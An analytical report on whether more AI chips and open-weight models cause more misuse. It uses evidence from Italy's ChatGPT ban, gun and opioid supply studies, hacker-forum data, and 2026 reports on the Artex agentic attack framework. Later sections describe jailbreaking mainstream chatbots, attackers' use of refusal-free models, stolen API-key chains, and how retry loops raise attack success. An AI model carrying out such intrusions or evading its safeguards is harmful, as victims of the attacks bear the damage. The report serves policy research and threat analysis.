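*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Users normally published a new version of some software on only 2.4% of days. Among Italian users, the chance of doing so on a given day appeared to fall by about 50% in the first two working days, then recovered. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and their overall activity on GitHub did not change significantly.

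A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that analysis with a larger one, which compared four working days before the ban with four after it for more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It found no significant overall effect on output, although Italian users resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Less experienced Italian users were about 10% more likely than usual to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, possibly because they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

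Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including all four weeks of the ban. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, but did not change significantly among the more experienced.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the length of the studies, since four days is very short for a software project. The groups also differ, because Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced users are roughly half of their sample, while Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter. Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user made any that day. Still, these studies used the same ban, the same website and similar countries, and their estimates range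 from a 50% drop to no overall effect. Data on crime are much worse, so a single study of how a ban affected crime would deserve a good deal of caution.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian company. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than those abroad. Bad news about the company would have reached both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference. A study of misuse could similarly compare fraudsters in different countries who target the same bank.

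### How many Italians got around the ban

Virtual private networks (VPNs) and Tor, a network that hides where users are connecting from, can make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italian interest in these tools would have been without the ban. On the first working day, Google's measure of searches about VPNs was 52.2 points above that estimate, and it averaged 20.6 points above over the week. The measure is relative, so these points aren't percentages of all Italian searches. The number of people using Tor bridges, entry points that are hard to block, rose by about 9%. In *Banning Disruptive Technologies is Likely Unpopular and Ineffective*, Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024) found users working together on ways around the ban.

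As Bonabi and colleagues explain, workarounds make the measured effect too small, because some people in the treated group never lose access. If u is the share of Italian programmers who used ChatGPT, v is the share of those who kept using it during the ban, and d is the drop in productivity among those who lost it, then

measured drop = u × (1 − v) × d.

Suppose 30% had used ChatGPT and half of those users got around the ban, though neither figure is known. The measured drop of 6.4% would then imply a drop of about 43% among those who lost access.

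Bonabi and colleagues tried to check whether VPN use affected their results by looking at only the first week of the ban, when they expected few people to have a VPN, and found similar results. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so people may have been getting around the ban that week too.

The two teams also disagree about which alternatives Italians had. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Europe. Both teams agree that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. They treat these drops as similar and conclude that few people switched to Copilot. The difference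 is within the margin of error, but a smaller drop in the supported languages is what one would expect if some people had switched.

The diluted estimate is more useful to a government considering a ban, because a real ban would have workarounds too. A fraudster who already buys stolen logins would probably get a VPN rather than give up. The undiluted estimate is better for judging how much people depended on ChatGPT.

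Italy's ban also left the stock unchanged. It removed permission to use one closed model, and the researchers measured legitimate work, so the results are only indirect evidence of how fewer chips or open models would affect crime. The US order of June 2026 would have cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, which removed US citizens as a possible comparison group for a study of misuse. A researcher would now have to compare misuse of Anthropic's services with misuse of other companies' services, but some of the customers Anthropic banned or blocked probably moved to those companies.

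### Using accidents in supply

Companies build data centres where they expect demand, so regions with more chips differ from other regions in many ways. An instrumental variable is something that changes the stock for reasons unrelated to misuse. Suppose a shortage of electrical equipment delays new data centres in some regions but not in others. If the delayed regions have 20% fewer chips and 2% fewer attacks, the estimated effect is

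2% ÷ 20% = 0.1,

so each 1% cut in chips reduces attacks by about 0.1%.

The delay must affect attacks only through the number of chips. That would be false if the same shortage also held up new offices and factories, because criminals in the region would then have fewer local businesses to attack. A change in export rules can alter a country's supply quickly, but it may not be a better instrument, because the political tensions behind new rules might also lead a government to sponsor more hacking.

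Even a valid instrument measures the effect of only the chips whose availability it changes. If most of the delayed data centres belonged to Google, the result would be weak evidence about the effect of chips at a small rental company that never checks its customers.

### Tracing the model or the chip

Investigators could avoid some of these statistical problems by finding out what each offender used. Casper and colleagues describe several tools for identifying models, including watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a developer puts into a model or its output. Someone who runs the model privately can switch off watermarks that depend on the software generating the text, so a more durable watermark has to be in the weights. If police seize a machine, researchers can also compare the weights of any model on it with those of known models, test whether developers trained the two independently,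 and sometimes work out which model came from which.

Chips are easier to identify than model weights, since servers have serial numbers and rental companies keep records. But identifying the chips is less useful for testing whether the stock caused the misuse, because an attacker who rented one machine could usually have rented another.

Tracing alone also can't show what would have happened without the model. Suppose investigators examine 100 successful attacks and find a new open model in 40 of them. If 30 of those 40 attackers could have succeeded with last year's models, the release was responsible for only 10 of the attacks. Investigators could estimate how many would have succeeded anyway by giving an older model the same target and instructions in a simulated network. They would also have to consider whether the 100 cases were typical, since careless attackers are more likely to leave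 a model behind for someone to find.

### Counting people who are not on any list

All of these methods need a measure of misuse, and most misusers don't appear in official records. Biologists face a similar difficulty with fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With offenders, two separate lists can take the place of the two catches. If the lists have n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> people and m people are on both, the estimated total is

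N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m.

Suppose police know of 200 people who sell access to jailbroken models, a security company knows of 150, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 10, or 3,000 sellers. Repeating the estimate after a major release would show whether the number had grown, but explaining why would require a comparison group.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. But the busiest sellers are easier to notice, so they tend to appear on both. If they account for most of the overlap, the true total is higher than 3,000. Sellers who use a different name on each forum cause the opposite error, because investigators miss that two entries are the same person. If the real overlap is 30, the total is 1,000.

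A survey can reach people whom no investigator has noticed, but they need a reason to be honest. In one technique, each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands on heads, and answers truthfully if it lands on tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission. If 1% of people have misused AI, 50.5% should say yes, compared with 50% if nobody has. With 1,000 people, the estimate of misuse has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, three times the rate being measured. Reducing that to a quarter of a point would take 160,000 people. For illegal guns and drugs, researchers can also use decades of records of seizures, hospital admissions and deaths.

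## What guns and prescription opioids show

Guns and prescription opioids both have a large legal supply, and a smaller group of people get them without permission. In the United States, a licensed gun dealer has to check a buyer's record and a pharmacist needs a doctor's prescription, but people can avoid these checks by stealing a gun or taking a relative's pills. Both products also kill people, and officials record the cause of every death, so researchers have decades of figures on the harm that don't depend on anyone catching the culprit.

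Researchers know less about how many guns there are. In *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), RAND, a US research organisation, estimated that there were between 265 million and 393 million privately owned guns. Most states keep no register of gun owners, so researchers have to estimate how common guns are in a particular county from indirect evidence.

### A gun magazine and a cause of death

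Duggan (2001), in *More Guns, More Crime*, used sales of the magazine *Guns & Ammo* as a proxy, meaning a quantity that is easy to measure and rises and falls with one that isn't. States with higher sales also had more gun shows, more fatal gun accidents and more people who told survey interviewers that they owned a gun. Duggan then compared changes in sales with changes in homicide from 1980 to 1998:

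change in log(homicides) = β × change in log(gun ownership) + other factors.

Here β is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. It was about 0.2, so 10% more gun ownership went with about 2% more homicide.

People might buy guns because crime is already rising, so Duggan looked at which came first. A 10% rise in gun ownership was followed by a 2.1% rise in homicides the next year, while a 10% rise in homicides was followed by a rise in ownership of only 0.2% to 0.3% the next year. Buyers also don't seem to have been anticipating a crime wave, because they would presumably have anticipated stabbings too, and changes in gun ownership had no significant relationship with later homicides by other means.

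Cook and Ludwig (2006), in *The social costs of gun ownership*, doubted that the magazine was a good proxy for gun ownership. They found that it tracked national surveys poorly over time and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They instead used the share of suicides that involve a gun, which is higher where more homes contain guns. Azrael, Cook and Miller, in *State and Local Prevalence of Firearms Ownership*, found that this share consistently beat other simple proxies in comparisons between places. The criminologist Gary Kleck, otherwise a critic of this research, found the same.

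Cook and Ludwig compared each year's homicide rate with the previous year's gun share of suicides in the 200 largest US counties from 1980 to 1999. They allowed for lasting differences between counties, for national trends, and for burglary and robbery, which might prompt people to buy a gun. They also tried smaller groups of counties and whole states. These are the elasticities:

| Places compared | All homicides | Gun homicides | Other homicides |
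|---|---|---|---|
| 200 largest counties | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| 100 largest counties | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 50 largest counties | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| States | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

All the estimates in the first two columns are statistically different from zero, but none in the last column is. The estimates are probably larger for larger places because the proxy is more accurate there. In a county with 50 suicides a year, chance alone gives the share involving guns a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and this random error pulls the estimated elasticity towards zero. Cook and Ludwig settled on an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.3 for all homicides.

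The result is less solid than the table suggests. Allowing each county its own long-term trend cut the estimates by about half, and the county results were no longer quite statistically significant.

Even if the estimates are right, very few of the additional owners are involved in a killing. With a homicide rate of 10 per 100,000 people, two people per household, handguns in 20% of households and an elasticity of 0.1, the number of extra homicides a year for each extra household with a handgun is

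0.1 × 0.0001 × 2 / 0.2 = 0.0001,

or one for every 10,000 households. Cook and Ludwig suspect that the typical route is a transfer from a legal owner to an illegal one. For victims aged 15 to 19, who often die in attacks by young criminals with second-hand guns, the state elasticity was 0.59. That is higher than for all ages, though the difference is within the margin of error and the two calculations used slightly different controls.

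### The total number of guns

Both studies measure how widespread gun ownership is, not the total stock of guns. About three quarters of US guns belong to the third of gun-owning households that have at least four guns. When a collector with ten guns buys an eleventh, the stock goes up but the share of households with a gun stays the same. Cook and Ludwig say they can't tell whether the eleventh gun does as much harm as the first.

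Some earlier researchers compared the total US stock of guns with the national crime rate. Duggan points out that they had only one observation a year, and that guns might have been increasing in one part of the country while crime rose in another.

Recent history doesn't suggest that the national total of guns would be much use for forecasting violence. *After the Uneasy Peace* (Sharkey, Menon and Shawah, 2026) describes how US violence roughly halved between the early 1990s and 2014, rose sharply until 2021 and fell again in 2023 and 2024. About one in twenty adults bought a gun for the first time between March 2020 and March 2022. Guns last for decades, so most of those were presumably still around when violence fell. Sharkey and colleagues treat the prevalence of guns as a reason the United States is vulnerable to surges of violence, but they don't try to use it to explain each surge.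 The stock could therefore raise the usual level of killing without helping to predict next year's figure.

### Kleck's criticisms

*The Impact of Gun Ownership Rates on Crime Rates* (Kleck, 2015) reviewed 41 studies containing 90 findings. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, only four of the findings came from analyses that used a validated measure of gun ownership, controlled for more than five other factors and dealt properly with the possibility that crime drives gun buying. Kleck also found that the better a study was by these standards, the less likely it was to link more guns with more crime.

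These standards are reasonable, and the third is the hardest to meet. RAND's own 2018 essay, as quoted in Crimbrary's *The Relationship between Firearm Prevalence and Violent Crime* (2018), concluded that newer studies found more violent crime where gun ownership had increased, but that the cause was unclear because people may buy guns when crime is high. Duggan, as well as Cook and Ludwig, point to the order of events and the lack of any clear effect on non-gun homicides. This evidence rules out a general rise in violence fairly well, but the cause could still be something that encourages shootings in particular, such as a gang feud that leads neighbours to arm themselves.

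Another critique, *Spurious regression and unfounded public policy advocacy*, attributes Cook and Ludwig's result to a "ratio fallacy". If an analyst divides two unrelated counts by the same population figure, the rates can move together because they share a denominator. The critique reports that the findings disappear after correcting for this. But the gun share of suicides isn't divided by population. The rate of homicides without guns also has the same denominator as the rate with them, so if the denominator were creating the link, the link should have appeared in the last column of the table as well.

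Cook and Ludwig stress, in a 2019 response to a related critique by Hayo, Neumeier and Westphal, that their proxy works only in places with enough suicides to give a stable ratio. That fits the pattern in the table, but it also means researchers can't use the method for small towns.

*Regulating Firearm Markets* (Rosenberg, 2024) uses California's records of every legal handgun purchase. The arrival of the first gun shop in a local market increased purchases by 30%, and the people who bought because of the new shop added to both homicides and suicides. Shops may open where demand is about to grow, so the timing of their arrival isn't quite random, but this is much closer to a direct test than studies that use magazine sales as a proxy.

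### Legal guns and stolen guns

If people who hold guns illegally do most of the harm, the number of stolen guns might predict that harm better than the number of owners. Stolzenberg and D'Alessio (2000) tested this with four years of data on South Carolina counties. They measured legal availability by the number of permits to carry a concealed weapon and illegal availability by the number of guns reported stolen, both per 100,000 people. Counties with more stolen guns had more violent crime, more gun crime and more gun crime by juveniles, while the number of permits made little or no difference.

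This falls short of proving that legal guns are harmless, though opponents of gun control took it as proof. One problem is that a permit count misses owners who keep a gun at home and never apply to carry it. The more basic problem is that thieves steal guns from legal owners. Suppose County A has 10,000 legal guns, County B has 20,000, and thieves take 1% of them. B then has 200 stolen guns to A's 100. An analyst who includes the counts of both legal and stolen guns in one formula will attribute all of B's additional crime to the stolen guns, even though B has more stolen guns only because it has more legal ones.

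A county with a lot of burglary will also have a lot of stolen guns, even if those guns don't lead to more crime. *Do more guns lead to more crime* (Khalil, 2017) addressed this problem by tracking police jurisdictions across the US from quarter to quarter. When gun thefts rose, gun assaults, gun homicides and gun robberies rose in later quarters, but crimes without guns did not change significantly, whereas a general rise in crime would have raised both. Rutgers–Camden's *Greater Availability of Stolen Firearms in U.S. Cities* describes a similar link between stolen guns and later gun homicides in 226 cities from 2010 to 2017.

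Yet criminals rarely say they stole their guns. In the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2016 survey of prisoners, only about 6% of those who had a gun during their crime had stolen it. About 43% got it on the street or from the underground market, 25% from a friend or relative or as a gift, and about 10% from a shop or another retail seller. A street buyer may not know or care whether the gun had been stolen. But in Chicago, fewer than 3% of the crime guns that police recovered had been reported stolen. Many thefts go unreported, but these shares are small enough to suggest that reported thefts are partly a sign of how easily guns reach criminals in a place, by whatever route, and not just a count of the guns criminals use.

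Legal supply also matters in some places. *Gun Dealer Density and Its Effect on Homicide* (Johnson and Robinson, 2024) found that homicides rose in the years after a county gained gun dealers, mostly in metropolitan areas and counties with a high percentage of Black residents. A national elasticity would not show this difference between places.

### Carry laws, which change the leak

Right-to-carry laws allow most adults to carry a concealed handgun in public. Duggan found no evidence that these laws led more people to own guns, but a gun in a parked car is easier to steal than one in a bedroom safe. The laws therefore come close to an experiment in which the stock stays the same and the diverted share (λ in the earlier formula) goes up.

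*More Guns, More Unintended Consequences* (Donohue et al., 2022) estimated that right-to-carry laws increased gun theft by about 35% in 47 large US cities, a result just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Sharkey and colleagues report that a later version put the increase at 50%. They also describe a North Carolina study by Stephen Billings, which found that people with new carry permits were more likely to have a gun stolen, and that violent gun crime in their neighbourhoods rose by almost 8%. The permit holders themselves were more law-abiding than average.

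Theft can't account for the whole effect of the laws, because Donohue and his co-authors found that police also solved a smaller share of violent crimes after the laws passed. Researchers still disagree about whether the laws increase violence. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of studies that compare each state with a weighted mix of similar states, calls the evidence inconsistent. One study of 33 states found more violent crime after the laws, but a commentary that repeated the analysis found decreases more often than increases.

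In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review of gun policies, with findings from 207 studies. According to the military website We Are The Mighty, RAND gives its strongest rating to the evidence that one common type of carry law increases homicides. RAND has also become more confident that laws requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides. Both kinds of law mainly affect who has a gun and where they take it. A permit rule may also reduce sales, but it doesn't remove guns that people already own.

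RAND found that differences in household gun ownership are associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined. This doesn't prove cause either, but ownership is plausibly a better guide to suicide than to homicide. People who die by suicide with a gun have often used one that was already in the home, so no diversion has to happen first.

Guns cross state borders, which makes it hard to relate a state's gun stock to its crime. In *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, Knight (2011) used police traces of crime guns and found that they tend to flow from states with weak gun laws to states with strict ones, especially nearby states. A count of the guns in a strict state would miss the supply in neighboring states.

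### A drug benefit for older people

The best evidence that a larger legal stock causes harm among unlicensed users comes from opioids. In January 2006, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, began to cover prescription drugs. This made opioid painkillers cheaper for older people, so legal supplies grew faster in states with more older residents.

*How Increasing Medical Access to Opioids Contributes to the Opioid Epidemic* (Powell, Pacula and Taylor, 2015) used this difference to study people too young to qualify for the new benefit. If more of them died of opioid overdoses in the states where older people got more opioids, the likely explanation is that some of those pills reached people they weren't prescribed for, perhaps because patients sold them or relatives took them.

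With invented numbers, the calculation works like this. Legal supply rises by 20% in an older state and by 10% in a younger one. Opioid deaths among people under 65 rise by 17% in the older state and by 10% in the younger. The older state therefore had 10 points more growth in supply and 7 points more growth in deaths, which gives an elasticity of

(17 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.7.

This is close to the real estimate. Powell and his co-authors found that 10% more legal supply led to about 7% more opioid deaths in the ineligible population and about 14% more admissions to substance abuse treatment.

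Their design avoids a decades-old objection to the gun studies. Demand from drug users might well increase the supply of opioids in a state, but it can't increase the number of older residents. The design assumes that deaths among younger people would otherwise have followed similar trends in states with older and younger populations. Doctors who got used to prescribing opioids to older patients may also have begun prescribing them more readily to younger ones. If so, some of the additional deaths would be due to licensed use, and the estimate would overstate diversion.

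An elasticity of 0.7 is several times Cook and Ludwig's range for guns. One reason may be that pills run out. Someone who misuses opioids every day needs a new supply every week, so a larger flow of prescriptions affects them repeatedly, while a robber needs only one gun, which will still work in ten years. In terms of the earlier formula, people who misuse opioids are more likely than robbers to want more than they can get.

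### From OxyContin to heroin

The history of OxyContin, a brand of slow-release painkiller, is a reason not to apply the estimate to a cut in supply and conclude that 10% fewer opioids would mean 7% fewer deaths.

People who misused OxyContin often crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once, then snorted or injected it. In August 2010 the manufacturer replaced the tablets with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Patients could still get the drug, but it was far less useful for getting high.

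Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change, since the new tablets should have made the most difference where misuse had been highest. OxyContin misuse did fall most in those states, but heroin deaths also rose most there, starting soon after the change. They found much less evidence that total overdose deaths had fallen. They estimated that the new tablets could explain up to 80% of the rise in US heroin deaths over the next few years.

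The policy would have looked like a success if the researchers had counted only OxyContin misuse, and like a disaster if they had counted only heroin deaths. A fair test of a restriction on supply has to include both the restricted product and whatever people switch to. The new tablets may also have prevented some people from ever starting to misuse opioids, a benefit that a comparison over a few years would mostly miss.

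Some people don't switch to another method when guns are harder to reach. Sharkey and colleagues describe a Swiss army reform in 2003 that left fewer military guns in people's homes. Gun suicides fell, and so did suicides overall. In Israel, army suicides fell by 40% after soldiers had to leave their weapons on base at weekends, although the army had as many rifles as before. A suicidal crisis may pass before the person finds another method, whereas someone dependent on opioids will soon look for a substitute.

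People addicted to opioids often look for another source when they lose their supply, and a ransomware gang that loses access to an AI model will probably do the same because it makes its money from attacks. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude picture of a classmate may give up if the first three websites are gone.

### How far the comparison goes for chips and weights

Like guns and pills, chips have owners and can be counted and stolen. It is therefore plausible that more chips in legal hands would mean more in illegal hands, as with guns, and that security at a warehouse or a small rental company would matter as much as the total number of chips.

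It would be a mistake to apply these elasticities directly to AI chips, though, because they come from much smaller changes in supply and nobody knows which of them chips would resemble. The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. An elasticity of 0.1 would imply 12% more misuse (3<sup>0.1</sup> = 1.12), 0.3 would imply 39% more, and 0.7 would imply 116% more. Distance also gives people some protection from guns, since Knight found that traffickers mostly supply nearby states, but a hacker can rent a chip on another continent as easily as one nearby.

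The Medicare design might work for access to closed models. Suppose a provider gave free accounts to every university student in some countries but not in others. Researchers could then look for a rise in AI-assisted fraud by people over 40 in the countries with free accounts. Few people over 40 are students, so a rise would suggest that students were selling or losing their logins. The researchers would need to know the fraudsters' ages and locations, which are much harder to find than the age on a death certificate.

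The comparison doesn't hold for open weights, which are non-rival. Someone who takes ten pills from a relative will run out, but a hacker who downloads GLM-5.3 can keep using it indefinitely. The Medicare design wouldn't work either, because anyone can download the weights, which leaves no ineligible group to study.

The maker of OxyContin replaced its tablets with ones that were harder to abuse. This worked as a restriction because people used up the old tablets, usually within months. A developer can't restrict an open-weight model this way. If Zhipu released a safer version of GLM-5.3, people who had saved the old one could keep using it.

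## What the data on AI misuse show

No official record shows whether a criminal used an AI model, or which one, in the way that a death certificate records a gunshot or an overdose. Researchers rely instead on what hackers write to each other, what victims report and what analysts find when they search for illegal images. For hacking and AI-made sexual images, there is enough of this evidence to ask whether misuse has grown with the number of chips or open models, with the capability of the best open model, or with some other factor.

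### What hackers wrote about AI

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels where people discuss hacking and online fraud. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched the collection for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two people analysed about 3,200 of these threads in detail, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

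Far fewer than 97,895 threads are about hacking with AI, because words like "model" also appear in unrelated discussions. The researchers used a small open model to sort the threads, and it labelled only 2,603 (2.7%) as about coding or hacking with AI. About a fifth of those were irrelevant. The sorting also missed other uses of AI, which the researchers hadn't told the model to look for. When they read threads chosen at random, they found that these uses were far more common.

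Until late 2024, sellers on most of the major forums advertised chatbots without safeguards. Interest in these chatbots had been falling since early that year, and they may never have helped much. Most posts asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used one to produce working tools. One well-publicised service soon closed, and people who said they had built it admitted that it only did what ChatGPT could do, without the restrictions. The service ran on GPT-J 6B, an open model that anyone could have used instead.

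GPT-J was an open model with no effective safeguards, and criminals knew about it. But it wasn't capable enough to turn a beginner into a hacker, and adding a thousand similar models to the stock of open models would not have changed that.

Forum members were much more interested in mainstream products. ChatGPT came up in more threads than any other product the researchers searched for, while WormGPT, a well-known criminal chatbot, never came up in more than about 25 threads at a time. At first, people found it easy to get around the mainstream models' safeguards. After late 2024, they complained that a new jailbreak usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some turned to open models on their own machines, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. But they found these models much worse and slower, and needed a lot of hardware to run them.

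Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards on closed models slow criminals down, even though a determined person can get past them. The forum posts support this for the period they cover. But the safeguards slowed criminals down only because open models were a poor substitute. As open models improve, a refusal from ChatGPT should matter less to someone who can get the same help from an open model.

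### Skill, money and saturation

On the forums, AI mostly saved time for people who could already program, who used it instead of searching the web for error messages. Beginners got code that didn't work and couldn't tell why, though many people had expected AI to let them do what only skilled hackers could do before. Beginners also had less need for AI because they could already buy or copy ready-made attack programs. For most of these people, a lack of AI was not what limited their hacking.

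Forum members used AI mainly in low-value schemes such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. These schemes had always depended on volume, which AI made easier to produce, but the returns fell. People who filled websites with AI-written text complained that their income was shrinking, partly because Google now puts its own AI summaries above the search results. Some romance scammers thought that potential victims were talking to chatbots instead.

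In the earlier formula, k, the harm per unit, fell as criminals used more units. In an invented example, 1,000 spam websites earn $10 a day each, and competition cuts this to $4 when there are 3,000. Use of AI has tripled, but the criminals' total daily income has risen by only a fifth, from $10,000 to $12,000.

The team later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The first sample averaged about 2,600 threads a month. If the two samples are comparable, the other 77,395 threads arrived over seven months, at about 11,000 a month, or four times the earlier rate. The 575 threads that the researchers analysed from the later sample suggest that the rise came from forum members taking up Claude for programming from January 2026, as ordinary software companies were doing. They used it mainly for general coding rather than for anything specific to crime. Many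 said they had finished a project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

Obvious scams also increased, usually run by people who pretended to resell access to Claude. Some of the cheap access advertised in underground markets therefore probably doesn't exist, and counting adverts would overstate the supply.

### When people stop talking about something

Monthly totals of discussion can't show whether interest in a tool fell because the tool failed or because it worked. Discussion of criminal chatbots declined after early 2024, and Hughes and colleagues think this is because the chatbots were disappointing. Discussion of using AI to write articles for spam websites also declined, but they think this is because people had worked out how to do it and no longer needed advice. Both explanations are plausible, and they rest on what people wrote in the threads.

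The forums are also open to anyone, so they provide little evidence about invite-only groups or governments. A hacker with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had been very useful, people would be selling tools and guides based on it, as they have with earlier methods. The researchers found hardly any such market up to July 2026. This is a good argument about beginners, who buy these products, but a weaker one about skilled groups that write their own.

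### The rise since September

On 24 November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a very different situation in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by three of its staff about attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs connect to an AI model and direct it through an attack with little human help. Developers designed them for red teams, which test an organisation's defences by trying to break in. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the officials as seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The officials think attacks have become faster and cheaper because people combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

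The framework getting the most attention is Artex, which a Chinese security engineer published for free on GitHub. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* dates the release to July 2026, though some accounts say August. Artex has no model of its own, but users can connect it to closed models such as Claude and GPT, or to DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Greig's (2026) *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* reports that the FBI examined copies controlled by attackers and found that most used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. Attackers liked the price and the lack of refusals.

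In an alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI links Artex to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. It also cites an attack on customers of a backup service, after which the intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems.

These reports may be consistent with the Cambridge study. Its data end on 10 July, while Artex came out in July or August, and the FBI says criminals have used it since at least August. The study also excludes state-backed hackers, who are among Artex's users. But the FBI says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. Hughes and colleagues had looked for this and not found it. If the FBI is right, one of the study's main conclusions was out of date within a few months.

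### What changed in the autumn

Open models had been plentiful for years before September, so their number can't explain the timing. This table compares it with some other possible causes:

| Possible cause | When it changed | Fit with a rise from September |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI chips | Grew steadily, by 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026 | Poor, because nothing jumped |
| Number of open models | Over 200,000 text models on one site by July 2025 | Poor |
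| Best open model | Large improvements in June and July 2026 | Good, but many attackers used cheaper models |
| Stolen and resold access | Sales rose sharply in early 2026 | Fair |
| Free attack frameworks | Artex appeared in July or August 2026 | Good, and investigators found it in attacks |

The evidence is strongest for the frameworks, because the dates match and there is also direct evidence that attackers use them. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI. Eric Loui, an analyst there, says that the models are often older and have weak safeguards, and that the software around them makes them dangerous. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in without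 explaining how, and the model found one in 90 minutes.

Software can make such a difference to the same model partly because an attack has many steps, and a failure at any of them can end it. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model has a 70% chance of completing each one. It finishes the attack only 2.8% of the time (0.7<sup>10</sup>). If a framework detects each failure and has the model retry that step once, with the same chance of success, the chance per step rises to 91% and the chance of finishing rises to 39% (0.91<sup>10</sup>). The attacker then succeeds about 14 times as often, with no increase in the total stock of compute or open model weights.

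The earlier formula for open weights, N × h(B), therefore needs another term. If T is the quality of the available tools, a better version is

misuse = N × h(B, T).

Better tools may do little for a model as weak as GPT-J. If a model has a 10% chance of completing each step, a second try raises that to only 19%, and a ten-step attack would still almost never succeed. The models available in 2026 were good enough for the tools to matter. The autumn rise is some evidence that the best open model matters, or at least the best cheap one, but someone who tracked only model releases would have expected the rise at the wrong time.

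Researchers could separate the effect of the models from that of the tools by comparing attacks that used the same framework with different models. If attackers with models from 2025 broke in nearly as often as those with models from summer 2026, most of the change came from the tools.

A framework, like model weights, is easy to copy. Artex's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but others kept copies, altered them and passed them on, and a commercial version now exists. Limiting chips or the release of new models wouldn't have taken Artex out of circulation either.

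### What "open model" means in these reports

An attacker can use a DeepSeek model without downloading it. Artex connects to outside providers, so many attackers may have opened an account with a company that hosts the model. They would then have had licensed access in this report's sense, at least until the company noticed the misuse. The reports that Chinese models were the most common don't indicate how many attackers used a private copy.

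Greig describes an Amazon investigation that found other groups using Artex to steal the keys to companies' AI accounts. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. To use invented figures, if each stolen key leads to the theft of 1.5 others, on average, before its owner cancels it, 100 keys lead to 150 and then to 225. If each leads to only 0.8, the operation dies out unless the thieves pay for some of the AI themselves. Whether such a scheme grows depends on how quickly companies spot and cancel stolen keys, and hardly at all on how many chips exist.

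The attackers mostly didn't need the best AI. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, they looked for problems that organisations had neglected for years, such as weak passwords and exposed interfaces. In May 2025 the NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security updates. It was right to expect more attacks, although many of the autumn's victims had simpler weaknesses than missing updates. The NCSC based its forecast on what it judged AI would soon be able to do, and this was probably more accurate than a forecast based on the number of models would have been.

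### How big the rise was

The phrase "a marked rise" could mean an increase of 30% or 300%. UA.News describes "several" incidents since September that involved these frameworks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that a further warning from the bureau in December gave no number of incidents, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

In the year to 31 August 2026, just before the rise began, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, or about 153 a month, which can serve as a baseline. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 337 of these needed the centre's support and 80 were nationally significant. According to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, by the technology trade body techUK, none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks that year had made a new kind of attack possible.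 If the centre publishes monthly figures for the autumn, they will show how far reports have risen above 153 a month, though warnings in the news may have led more victims to report attacks.

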